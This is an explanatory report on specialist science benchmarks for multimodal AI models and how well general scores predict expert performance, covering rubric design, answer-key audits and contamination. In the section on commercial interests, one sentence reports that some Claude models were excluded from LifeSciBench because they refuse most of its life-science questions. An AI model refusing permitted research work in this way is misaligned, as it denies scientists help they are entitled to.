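# Specialist science benchmarks for multimodal AI models, and how far general scores predict expert performance

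## What general and specialist benchmarks measure

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes text, images and sometimes other data as input and answers in text. Examples include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which can answer questions about a photograph or chart that a user uploads. Developers and buyers compare these models using benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Every model gets the same questions, and its score is usually its accuracy, the share of questions it gets right.

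The marking method depends on the form of the answer. In a multiple-choice test, a short program reads off the letter the model chose. If the answer is a number or a phrase, a second language model, called an automated grader, compares it with the ground truth, which is the answer the benchmark's makers treat as correct. Open-ended answers need a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Models' answers also vary between attempts, so some testers ask each question several times and average the results.

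A general benchmark covers many subjects and is used to rank models overall. A specialist benchmark takes its data and tasks from a scientific field, and people who work in that field set or check the answers. Developers mostly advertise new models with general scores. Scientists who build their own tests often say they do so because general scores do not predict how well a model will do on expert work, though whether they are right depends a good deal on what "predict" means.

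### An exam question and a laboratory question

The best-known general test with images is MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning). Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) took its 11,500 college-level questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks in six disciplines and 30 subjects. A standard question has an image and four answer options.

Some MMMU questions can be answered without the image. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng et al., 2024) tested text-only language models on them. One question shows a political cartoon and asks which group most strongly supported the Grange, a nineteenth-century American organisation. Llama-3-70B picked "Western farmers" from general knowledge. Another question asks for the labels on a diagram of a virus infecting a bacterium. The same model wrote that it saw no image, then chose the option that lists the stages in their usual order.

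MMMU-Pro revises MMMU to remove questions that models can answer without the images. Four text-only models each tried the questions ten times, and MMMU-Pro dropped every question that at least three of them got right more than five times. It then sampled 60 of the remaining questions in each of the 30 subjects and raised the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o proposed the extra wrong answers, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed the result twice. The reviewers removed 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730. Each question exists in two formats, once as text plus image and once as a screenshot or photo of the whole question, and the official score is the average of the two.

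Scores fell by 16.8 to 26.9 points. GPT-4o fell from 69.1% on MMMU to 54.0% on the ten-option questions and 49.7% on the screenshots. The models' ranking changed much less. No model moved more than two places with ten options, but one moved nine places in the screenshot format.

Today's best models have also nearly saturated MMMU-Pro. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, the results page of an independent testing firm, lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. Vals AI, another testing company, has stopped running the test on new models. Its *MMMU Pro* (2026) shows a top score of 90.64%, for Claude Fable 5.1, with the ten best models within two and a half points of each other. Vals AI puts the sampling error at about one point, so the ranking within that group means little. The two companies' scores are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis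 uses ten answer options and Vals AI uses four. Vals AI also notes that the leading models have passed the best human experts, who scored 88.6%, but that score is from the original MMMU. Yue and colleagues estimated human performance on MMMU-Pro from the older results and did not run a new trial.

*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) has 161 questions on images that biotechnology staff work with, including gels, micrographs, plasmid maps (diagrams of small loops of DNA) and views of protein structures. In a gel, an electric current separates proteins or DNA into bands by size. To read one, a scientist has to find the right lane and band, compare the band's darkness with a control, and know what the darkness represents. Reading a micrograph, a picture taken through a microscope, may require counting cells that touch or overlap. The questions are not multiple choice, and a model can't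 get the count from general knowledge of biology.

Lau and colleagues print two questions on flow cytometry side by side. In flow cytometry, a machine passes cells one at a time through a laser beam and records how each one glows and scatters light. Scientists then draw boundaries, called gates, around groups of cells on a plot. The first question, from Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of very hard academic questions, shows three histograms and asks which antibody stained all the cells. The answer is A. The second, from VIALS, asks for the difference between the largest and smallest background-corrected yields of one cell type per 100,000 events. The answer is 989. To answer it, a model has to read several values off the plots, subtract the background, rescale and compare, and one misread percentage makes the answer wrong.

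Lau and colleagues tested whether the images in VIALS are closer to professional work than the biology and chemistry images in Humanity's Last Exam by having experts rate both sets without knowing the source. The experts said 63% of the VIALS images resembled professional work, against 22% of those from Humanity's Last Exam. The gap was narrower on whether reading the image has commercial or economic value, at 81% against 66%. The experts were VIALS's own reviewers, who might have favored its images, but they rated only questions that others had written and still judged that more than a third of the VIALS images did not resemble professional work.

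*Scientists' First Exam* (PrismaX Team, 2025), from a group at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents 830 questions in 66 tasks across astronomy, chemistry, and the earth, life and materials sciences. Some of the questions use spectra, which plot the strength of a signal against something like wavelength or mass. In one task, the model must identify the three substances in a composite material from its X-ray diffraction pattern and a list of candidates. The data come from raw scientific files, all of which the team converted to images. A working scientist would open the files in software, so this test too differs from laboratory practice.

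A benchmark with "science" in its title can be general or specialist. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took the 1,019 questions in *MME-SCI* from mock papers for Chinese high-school exams, keeping those that three very high-scoring students got wrong or found confusing. When the whole question was given as an image, the best model scored only 41.32%. Hard exam questions also produce low scores, so a low score is poor evidence that a test resembles research.

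### Order, level and usefulness

A general score could predict specialist performance in three senses, and people who disagree about it often have different ones in mind. It could predict the order of the models, so that whichever model leads on MMMU-Pro also leads on reading gel images. It could predict the level, so that one could roughly estimate a model's specialist score from its 85% on the general test. Or it could predict usefulness at work, so that scientists who use the higher-scoring model finish sooner or make fewer mistakes. Later sections test each sense separately.

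A laboratory that has already decided to use a model and is choosing between two needs to know only which ranks higher. A laboratory that wants to let a model read its blots unsupervised needs to know how accurate the model is, how often it repeats a correct answer, how easily a person can spot a wrong one, and how long the checking takes. On VIALS, the two best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, averaged 26.5%, but they got fewer than 17% of the tasks right on all three attempts.

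Researchers use a rank correlation to measure how closely two tests agree on the order of models. It ranges from 1, when the orders are the same, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other, and is near 0 when they are unrelated. The most common version, Spearman's rho, is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests and *n* is the number of models. Here are five models from 2024 and 2025, with MMMU-Pro scores from Vals AI and specialist scores from the English version of *Scientists' First Exam*.

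| Model | MMMU-Pro (%) | Rank | Specialist test (%) | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.34 | 1 | 8.04 | 5 | 16 |
| o3 | 80.42 | 2 | 34.08 | 1 | 1 |
| o1 | 77.41 | 3 | 32.19 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.39 | 4 | 30.88 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 62.16 | 5 | 27.15 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so rho is 1 − 120/120 = 0. Taken at face value, the order on the general test doesn't help predict the order on the specialist one. Kendall's tau, the other common rank correlation, is based on pairs of models. Six of the ten pairs are in the same order on both tests and four are in the opposite order, so tau is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

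But Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.04% is an artifact of the set-up. The PrismaX Team limited every answer to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Gemini used them all on reasoning before it reached an answer. The remaining four models, all from OpenAI, rank in the same order on both tests, so rho is 1 without Gemini. Their scores still differ between the tests. o3 drops from about 80% on MMMU-Pro to 34% on the specialist test, and its lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 18 points to 7.

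### What entitles anyone to read more into a score

Psychologists faced this problem with intelligence and personality tests long before language models existed, and AI researchers have adopted two of their terms. Construct validity is how far a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Predictive validity is how well a test's score predicts performance outside the test.

A benchmark can predict performance on other tests well and still be a poor measure of what it is meant to test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and looked closely at BBQ, which developers report as a measure of social bias. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.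 The ranking of models on BBQ accuracy followed their ranking on reasoning tests more closely than their ranking on other bias tests, so BBQ might predict reasoning performance quite well but be a doubtful measure of bias.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) argues that a benchmark score alone supports only an inference about how the model would do, on average, on further questions from the same source. Even that requires that the questions played no part in building the model, that they are independent samples from one population, and that there are enough of them. Any broader conclusion needs extra assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask researchers to state the inference and the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each assumption, and limit the inference to what the evidence supports. For MMMU-Pro, the score alone supports an inference about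 college exam questions that text-only models could not guess. Extending that inference to gels assumes that whatever separates models on exam questions also separates them on gels, which has to be tested.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts read 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. They found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, in that they offered some justification of their own, for example that the tasks came from real programming work. This does not mean that those benchmarks are valid or that the others are invalid. Of the 445 articles, 35.2% compared the new benchmark with existing ones on similar abilities, 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

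The review covers only articles from six machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those published in specialist science journals. Two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement). The review is therefore a fair description of habits in mainstream AI research, but it provides no evidence on whether chemists or biologists validate their tests better.

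### The case for specialist tests

Supporters of specialist tests make four claims.

Anyone can recognise the objects in a holiday photograph, but reading a gel or a spectrum means interpreting position, spacing and intensity using conventions that the image does not explain. The errors on VIALS fit this account. When Lau and colleagues had a language model sort the errors, between 83% and 93% of each model's errors were failures to read the image correctly. Miscounting and mismeasuring were the most common, at 28.2% to 41.8%, while misapplied scientific principles made up only 2.3% to 6.4%. These results give the account some support, but a simple weakness at counting small objects would produce much the same pattern, and that weakness might show up on a general test with crowded pictures.

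Scientific categories are also finer than everyday ones, and many are rare. A model that recognizes a crystal lattice may not know which crystal group it belongs to, and may have seen few examples in training. The PrismaX Team found that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored below the 7-billion-parameter version, and they suggest that developers had not increased the scientific data in step with model size. This is a conjecture, since scores cannot show what the training data contained. MMMU-Pro also covers each subject thinly, with at most 60 questions. At that size, the sampling error on a score near 90% is about four points, so a biologist can learn very little about the difference between two good models from their biology scores alone.

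Real tasks require a model to use the evidence in an image correctly and to give an exact output, such as a concentration, a temperature or a box around the right region. In *Scientists' First Exam*, the 16 models averaged 33.35% in English on multiple-choice questions and 19.27% on questions that required an exact answer. This 14-point gap overstates the added difficulty of giving an exact answer by an unknown amount, because the two formats used different questions and guessing raises multiple-choice scores. In a task on satellite and radar images, the models had to draw a box around a target, and the overlap with the correct box averaged around 4%.

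General indices, which combine a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, contain few tests with images. The research group Epoch AI presents its Epoch Capabilities Index as a single "general capability" scale. The group currently lists 59 benchmarks for the index, and the list does not include MMMU or MMMU-Pro. At least two of the 59 include image questions, namely Humanity's Last Exam and ScienceQA, a collection of school-level science questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes that firm's index as "primarily text-based". A cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam makes up 10% of the index, and 272 of its 1,000 questions have an image, so these image questions account for under 3% of the index. Another component, weighted at 5%, supplies pictures of document pages but also their full text. The firm reports MMMU-Pro and its own run of VIALS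 separately.

Indices for particular professions can also omit specialist skills. The healthcare index in Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* combines medical knowledge, office work, long patient records, business software, avoidance of invented facts, and reasoning, but has no dedicated test of medical images. A radiology department could not tell from that index whether a model reads scans well, unless skill with images rises with the other skills it measures.

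### The case against

Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by the ability each is supposed to measure and compared model rankings within and between the groups. Rankings on knowledge tests matched those on reasoning tests about as closely as rankings on two reasoning tests matched each other. Many researchers explain such results by a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this factor largely reflects model size. If image reading is tied to the same factor, a specialist test mostly repeats, at great expense, what a general score already shows. Desai and colleagues did not test this, because none of their categories covers reading scientific images. Their models also ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters,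 and rankings on almost any two tests would agree to some extent across so wide a range.

The same study also found that benchmarks sharing a marking format ranked models more alike than benchmarks sharing a subject, which weakens the argument from low correlations. In a regression on both, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for subject. The effect of subject vanished when the regression distinguished only between tests marked by an automated grader and all others. VIALS uses free answers and an automated grader, while MMMU-Pro uses multiple choice, so any difference in how they rank models may come from the format and have little to do with biology.

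Specialist tests are also small. VIALS has 161 questions, so the choice of questions alone puts a 95% margin of up to about seven points either way around a score of 26.5%. Its published error bars reflect only the variation between repeated attempts. Its larger domains have 23 questions each, so one question is worth more than four points. Specialist tests are hard to enlarge because they need expert labour. VIALS drew on 31 contributors, most of them with doctorates, and each independent attempt at a question took an expert 16 minutes on average. Even the high-school questions of Ruan and colleagues took about 300 person-days. A small team doing such slow work also has fewer chances to catch a mistake like the token limit that badly lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score.

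Some benchmarks come from companies with a commercial stake in the field being tested. Handshake AI employees built VIALS with contributors from the company's own talent network, and a company that supplies experts has an interest in showing that models still fall short of them. The catalogue on Artificial Analysis' site has other examples: a legal benchmark from Harvey, a medical-records benchmark from Wisedocs, a coding benchmark from Cognition and a health benchmark from OpenAI. A commercial stake does not make a test wrong, but it does make replication by outsiders more valuable. VIALS reports its checks in some detail, including independent attempts by a second expert and human marking of 4,685 answers that agreed with the automated grader 99.9% of the time.

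General tests have these faults too. Epoch AI relies on scores reported by the developers themselves for 14 of the 59 benchmarks in its index, and it corrects for an error rate of more than 40% in the first version of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. But because the index combines 59 benchmarks, one bad test shifts a model's overall score only a little. A laboratory that picks its model using a single specialist test has no other scores to offset that test's errors.

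## How experts write the tasks and the marking schemes

A laboratory that relies on one specialist score is trusting the people who wrote the tasks and decided what counts as a correct answer. OpenAI published LifeSciBench, a test of biology and drug research, in June 2026. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues describe each stage of the test's construction and print six of its 750 tasks with their rubrics, which is enough to follow the test from the first survey to the final mark.

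### From a survey to 750 tasks

Liu and colleagues first asked practicing scientists which kinds of work they do most often in applied research. They sorted the replies into seven categories: handling evidence, analysis, design and optimization, scientific reasoning, validation and operations, communication, and translation (connecting laboratory results to patients). The test is therefore based on what scientists report doing, but the paper doesn't say how many replied. The categories also hold very different numbers of tasks. Only nine of the 750 concern communication, according to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), so readers can learn almost nothing about that skill from the overall score.

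The 173 scientists who wrote the tasks all had a PhD in a relevant subject and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. OpenAI chose them to cover computational, experimental, translational and clinical work, and they wrote a little over four tasks each on average. Their background suits a test of applied research, much of it drug discovery, but it makes a good score poor evidence of a model's ability in ecology or plant science.

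Each task consists of a request, any files needed to answer it, and a rubric. The requests read like messages to a knowledgeable colleague, and many are deliberately somewhat open, so that the model has to judge how much detail to give. The model may search the web, but it gets only one turn, so it cannot ask what the scientist meant. About 53% of the tasks need files, with an average of two or three each. The 1,062 files include gels, microscope images, spreadsheets, DNA sequences and scientific articles. The models passed tasks with files less often than text-only tasks.

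Authors then ran every draft through automated checks, six times on average for the tasks that were kept. Expert reviewers examined each draft in at least two rounds, with no upper limit. They checked that the rubric gave no points for anything outside the request, that the task needed judgment and could not be solved by looking something up, that the science was right, and that the text was free of errors.

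Each task also needed either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among experts in the field. The paper does not report how many experts judged each task. With fewer than ten, the 90% threshold requires all of them to agree. The rule keeps out answers that reflect only the author's opinion, but it also excludes questions on which competent scientists disagree, which are common in research.

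Another 453 experts rated the finished tasks. Their average experience was 12 years, and 97% held a doctorate. Of these reviewers, 98.3% agreed that the tasks reflected realistic work, and 96.6% agreed that the tasks were strong test items. The share who strongly agreed on realism is 86.8% in the paper but 90.4% in OpenAI's announcement, and neither document explains the difference.

These ratings are good evidence that the tasks look familiar to people in the field, but weaker evidence that the rubrics are right, because the reviewers did not try to solve the tasks, as far as the paper reports. VIALS had tougher checks on both points, and its blind comparison with another test gave a much lower figure for realism, 63%. The LifeSciBench reviewers had no second test to compare with. One contractor, Tacit Co., coordinated both the task writers and the reviewers, and Tacit Labs staff are among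 the paper's authors.

### Marking one answer

One of the printed tasks uses measurements of gene activity at many small spots across a preserved slice of a patient's cervical tumor. The model gets the data in three files and must sort the spots into four groups, name the main cell type in each group, and recommend the one or two most promising targeted therapies. These therapies find cancer cells by a protein on the cell surface, the antigen, and attack them with a drug or immune cells. A good antigen is common in the tumor and rare elsewhere, so the model must also report how often its chosen antigens appear inside and outside the tumor.

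The rubric has three parts:

- **Analysis, 30 points.** An answer earns 10 points for identifying two groups as tumor, 5 for a group of cancer-associated fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells that support the tumor), 5 for a group of other supporting tissue, and 10 for noticing that no group consists of immune cells.
- **Targets, 21 points.** Naming each of five antigens earns 3 points. Another 6 points go to the correct figures for one of them, F3. It appears in 90–100% of tumor spots but also in 80–90% of the others, so a drug aimed at F3 might hit a good deal of healthy tissue.
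- **Treatment, 25 points.** Choosing the antigens NECTIN4 and HER3 for this patient earns 5 points each, and naming a suitable drug for each earns 6. The last 3 points go to a remark that checkpoint inhibitors, a different class of drug, may work poorly in a tumor without a distinct group of immune cells.

An automated grader marks each criterion separately, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. The pass mark is 70%. An answer that earns all 30 analysis points and all 21 target points but recommends no treatment gets 51 of 76 points, or 67%, and fails. That seems right, since the scientist asked for a recommendation.

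But the 76 points cover only the criteria Liu and colleagues print. According to a caption, each of the five antigens has its own criteria for the reported figures, but the paper shows only those for F3. If the other four antigens carry 6 points each, as F3 does, the full rubric totals 100, and the answer with no recommendation gets 75 and passes. The table compares this answer with two others under both totals.

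| Answer | Printed criteria (76 points) | Probable full rubric (100 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full analysis, all five antigens with their figures, no treatment | 51 (67%), fails | 75, passes |
| Full analysis, discusses and recommends only NECTIN4 | 47 (62%), fails | 53, fails |
| Full analysis, discusses and recommends only NECTIN4 and HER3 | 61 (80%), passes | 73, passes |

The second answer fails either way, although the request allows a single recommendation. None of the criteria printed for the six tasks subtracts points, so a model scores higher by listing every plausible antigen than by choosing one and defending it. The remark about checkpoint inhibitors also earns points, although the request doesn't mention them. The reviewers' first check was meant to prevent that kind of mismatch between request and criteria.

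Work that would fail in the laboratory can also pass the 70% threshold. In another task, the model plans a Golden Gate assembly, which joins pieces of DNA by giving their ends short matching overhangs. The rubric totals 100 points, including items omitted from the printed version. The model loses 6 points for a wrong overhang at the far end of the last piece, or 8.5 if it also gets the matching overhang on the receiving DNA wrong. The plan would still score above 90%, but the last piece would not join.

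Some rubrics give the final verdict very little weight. One task asks whether an experiment in mice carrying human brain immune cells is enough to support an antibody against the protein PILRA as an Alzheimer's treatment. The intended answer is no, which is worth 5 of 72 points. An answer that listed every limitation of the mouse model and then concluded "yes" could score 93%. Exactly half of the points depend on the idea that the antibody would also act on immune cells outside the brain, so an expert who said no for other good reasons without raising it would fail.

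Another task includes an image of a mouse brain stained for three genes and asks whether those markers are good enough to outline single neurons. The paper prints 24 of the more than 50 criteria, and a model could meet all 24 from general knowledge of the markers without looking at the image. The unprinted criteria may well depend on the image, but a task that includes an image doesn't necessarily test image reading. Yue and colleagues revised MMMU because of the same weakness.

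The test's rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task, which is detailed enough to show partial success. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life-science research, averaged 57.6% of the points but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half of the points but passed on fewer than a fifth of its attempts. The pass rate depends on the threshold OpenAI chose, and the paper gives no reason for setting it at 70%.

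The grader's reliability is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues say that experts re-marked a sample of answers, but they do not report how often the experts and the grader agreed. The 99.9% agreement on VIALS does not carry over to LifeSciBench, because most VIALS answers are short, while a LifeSciBench criterion may require the grader to decide whether a paragraph "acknowledges" a risk.

### Separating perception from reasoning

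A total score does not show where a model went wrong. A wrong cancer recommendation could come from bad grouping, gaps in the model's knowledge of the drugs, or a faulty comparison of the two. *Scientists' First Exam* addresses this by assigning each task to one of three levels. Two to five experts in each discipline designed the tasks, and other experts cross-checked the questions and answers.

The 202 perception questions are about what is in the image, such as the shape of a galaxy or the number of certain peaks in a mass spectrum. The 503 understanding questions require knowing what the signal means, for example to estimate a star's metal content from its light. The 125 reasoning questions require comparing images. In one, the model is given images of a patch of sky before and after a possible event, along with the difference between them, and must decide whether something like an exploding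 star has appeared.

The 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 32.0% on perception, 24.8% on understanding and 22.9% on reasoning in English. The PrismaX Team compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with its later reasoning model o3 and found that understanding barely changed (30.0% to 30.3%), while reasoning rose from 26.6% to 36.5%. They suggest that newer models have improved more in reasoning than in knowledge. With 125 questions, each reasoning score has a sampling error of about four points, so the gain is only suggestive.

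The levels are also less separate than their names imply. In the X-ray diffraction task, for example, a model has to see where the peaks are, know which peaks each substance produces, and match the two. A mistake at any step leads to a wrong answer, even though the task is classed as "reasoning". The three levels also use different images, and the perception and reasoning tasks cover different subjects, so a gap between levels may partly reflect a gap between subjects such as galaxies and crystals. Asking all three kinds of question about each image would show more clearly where a model fails, but would take more expert work per image.

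### Where the correct answers come from

LifeSciBench uses expert judgment as its ground truth. This is often the only option, because no experiment can settle whether a research plan is sensible. Agreement among experts shows that specialists regard an answer as good practice, but not that a different answer is bad. One task is to criticize a study of chemical marks on DNA in liver disease, and 10 of its 68 points go to recommending a particular quality-control method from a specific software package. A scientist who preferred another sound method would lose those points.

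Experts also write tasks from published findings. *SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, contains 405 questions in physics, biology and chemistry that require a model to predict the result of a real experiment from its description. Experts chose papers that first appeared online after March 31, 2025, extracted the set-up and the measurements, and took the answer from the reported result. Of the questions, 40% are multiple choice, 32% are free answer, and 28% require a number within a range that the experts consider reasonable.

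In one question, researchers froze marine worm larvae after exposing them to one of several protective chemicals for three minutes, and the model has to predict which chemical gave the best survival. The correct answer is that all the chemicals tested on their own did equally well. This answer has an advantage over opinion because it was observed in an experiment, but it comes from one laboratory and the study might not replicate. The result might also be impossible to predict from the description.

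Many SciPredict questions seem to be unanswerable without doing the experiment. Human experts, answering questions in their own subfields, got about 20% right, and the models got between 14% and 26%. The experts were right about 80% of the time on questions they considered answerable without the experiment, and about 5% of the time on those they considered unanswerable. So a low score on SciPredict reflects both poor reasoning and unpredictable outcomes. The models' accuracy barely changed with their own ratings of confidence or feasibility, so a scientist could not use those ratings to tell which predictions to trust. The models tested, among them GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are now several generations old.

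The third source is synthetic data, where the test's makers know the answer because they generated the data. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) contains genetics problems of this kind for AI agents, models that can write and run code over many steps. Two months later, Li and Ho released *GeneBench-Pro* (2026), a harder version with 129 problems. For each problem, they write a program that simulates a realistic, messy dataset with known flaws. They then run plausible but wrong analyses and check that these give clearly different answers. A model passes if its number falls within a set tolerance of the correct one.

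Their worked example is a screening program for a disease that a child can inherit only if both parents carry a faulty gene, which Li and Ho call DRX1. The model gets five tables and estimates the risk that remains for a couple after one partner tests negative. Counting the positive tests gives the wrong answer for at least three reasons:

- Some signals look like a missing stretch of DNA but come from a similar sequence elsewhere.
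- The test is worse at finding one type of fault in people of African ancestry, so an average detection rate understates their remaining risk.
- Only some of the potential partners took the test, and the question is about all of them.

In a correct analysis, the person with the negative test has a 0.0396 chance of being a carrier, and the chance of an affected pregnancy is 0.00277. The second figure is the first multiplied by the share of carriers among the partners and by one quarter, so about 28% of the partners must be carriers.

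Li and Ho mark answers against what the simulated sample shows, rather than the number they typed into the simulation. If they set a carrier rate of 5% and the sample contains 4.6%, the correct answer is about 4.6%, because that is what a perfect analyst would find. Synthetic data are therefore the strongest of the sources for checking whether an answer follows from the data, but they don't show whether the data resemble real life. A carrier rate of 28% would be high for most inherited diseases of this type, and the prompts falsely describe the data as coming from a real experiment. The program can also contain mistakes, and outside reviewers found some in the answer keys.

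The fourth source is recorded laboratory decisions, which Gamow Labs' LabBench uses. Suppose a team had ambiguous results for two compounds and chose to continue with the first. A test could present the same results to a model and mark the team's choice as correct. Unlike an invented task, the record shows what competent people did when time and money were at stake. But it does not show that they chose well, because nobody learned what would have happened with the second compound. The team may also have acted on a tight budget or a supplier's delay that nobody recorded.

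Li and Ho's argument against tests built on historical data also applies here. Real data usually permit several defensible choices at each step, and a model that makes a different but equally good choice early on will reach a different answer. The problem grows with the length of the task. If competent analysts matched the recorded choice 90% of the time at each of six steps, only 53% of them would match it at all six, and the test would fail the rest. The median GeneBench-Pro problem has six such decision points, which is why Li and Ho simulated data in which only one route is defensible.

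### Keeping the answers from the models

A model that has seen the answers during training, or can find them online, may score well without having the skill being tested. The defenses depend on where the answers come from. SciPredict relies on its publication date to prevent this, and Sehwag and colleagues also switched off web search so that models could not find the paper and copy the result. The date protects the test only against models whose training data end before it. A model trained in 2026 may have read many of the papers, so the questions will need to be replaced regularly.

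Simulated data partly solve this, because no paper contains the answer to a problem that Li and Ho invented. They also avoided well-known textbook cases and let each outside reviewer see only their assigned problems. They published ten problems, gave another 50 to Artificial Analysis for independent testing, and kept the remaining 69 to themselves.

LifeSciBench allows unrestricted web browsing, which makes the tasks more realistic but leaves secrecy as its main protection against models looking up the answers. Liu and colleagues say that licensing, privacy and biological safety may limit the release of tasks and rubrics. The six printed examples are now easy to find, so a fair score should leave them out. *Scientists' First Exam* is the most exposed of these tests, because the PrismaX Team has put the whole dataset online and drew much of its material from public databases such as PubChem,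 a catalogue of chemicals. A model might recognize a molecule from the database entry and recall its properties without interpreting the image.

Outsiders cannot check tasks that are kept secret. Readers can see the mismatches in the cancer rubric only because OpenAI published it, and nobody outside the company can tell how common such mismatches are in the other 744 tasks. Secrecy also doesn't keep a test from the company that wrote it. There is no sign that OpenAI trained its models on LifeSciBench tasks, but outsiders have only the company's word for that.

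### The cost of experts and the interests of those who pay

Expert time is the main expense. GeneBench-Pro's reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours. At $200 an hour, the rate in OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), one attempt would cost $4,000 to $8,000, compared with several dollars for a model's attempt. Having a human attempt all 129 problems once would cost roughly half a million to a million dollars, which is a likely reason OpenAI reports no human pass rate.

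The expense encourages developers to use AI to help build the tests. Li and Ho used OpenAI's GPT models to find weak problems and make them harder. This could bias the test against those models, since the process removed what GPT found easy. OpenAI raised this concern and reported that competitors' models, when released, at best matched the GPT model then available. It also predicted that models might saturate the test by the end of 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed the model of that name at 37.1%. It listed the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3%, up from 28.7% in June, so changes to the test or its settings probably account for some of the apparent progress.

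Few universities could pay for hundreds of expert authors and reviewers, so companies with a commercial interest have built many of the existing benchmarks. Scale AI, which made SciPredict, sells expert-written data to AI developers. Its paper reports that background notes written by experts raise the models' accuracy by about three points on average. That may be true, but it also helps Scale AI sell its data.

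OpenAI has a more direct interest in LifeSciBench because its own model, GPT-Rosalind, ranked first. In June it scored 57.6%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (51.9%), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (51.5%), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (47.9%) and xAI's Grok 4.3 (39.9%). The trade magazine R&D World noted that OpenAI framed an update of GPT-Rosalind around the test. The model is now a commercial product, and its published prices take effect on October 5, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*.

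One would expect a model specialized in life science to lead this test if the test works, but also if OpenAI had shaped the test and the model around the same idea of good scientific work. The scores can't distinguish the two explanations. The test does not seem to favor OpenAI's models in general, since Gemini 3.1 Pro finished within half a point of GPT-5.5 and had the best score of any model on 214 tasks.

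The June comparison included no Anthropic model, although Li and Ho tested Claude Opus 4.8 on GeneBench-Pro the same month. In September, OpenAI said it had left out Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refuse most of the questions. That explanation does not cover Claude Opus 5, which also has no LifeSciBench score. There are therefore no competitors' scores to compare with GPT-6 Astra's 60.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 59.9%, which come from a version labeled "Gold v1" that may differ from the June test.

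GeneBench-Pro has a better safeguard, because Artificial Analysis can run 50 of its problems on any company's models. Most models, including OpenAI's strongest, scored lower on those 50 than on the full set, so OpenAI did not give Artificial Analysis an easy selection. Liu and colleagues describe no such arrangement for LifeSciBench.

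## Errors and disagreement in expert answers

Every benchmark score depends on the answer key. Reviewers usually check a key by reading an answer that someone else has already written, which probably makes them more inclined to agree with it. In an audit, other experts recheck the answers to published questions. Humanity's Last Exam is the best example of what audits find, because anyone can download its 2,500 questions and several groups have checked them.

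### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for scientists, published an audit of the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that have no image. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its own literature-searching agent, Crow, and some independent specialists. Published research contradicted about 30% of the answer keys and supported about 50%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the contradicted share as 29%, or about 93 questions. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

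The test's organizers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, replied in their *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Before release, they had paid for two rounds of checking in which students from leading US universities solved a sample of questions in full. When a student disputed an answer key, the student, the question's author and the organizers discussed it until they agreed. From these checks, the organizers estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public keys. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions gave about 18%. That figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a key as disputed, a rule the organizers say is close to FutureHouse's method.

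The samples were small. Each round covered 200 questions, so the margin on 15.4% is about five points either way.

The organizers also argue that outsiders misjudge some answer keys. Some questions draw on the author's own experiments, which no literature search can confirm, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the options given. Both points are fair, and letting authors reply does keep hasty reviewers from rejecting correct answers. But authors had a stake in the outcome, because accepted questions earned them co-authorship and the best 550 won prizes of $500 to $5,000. An answer that only its author can confirm is a poor standard for marking anyone else's, though it may well be right. The original reviewers could not have settled the matter either, because the organizers did not expect them to verify the full accuracy of each solution.

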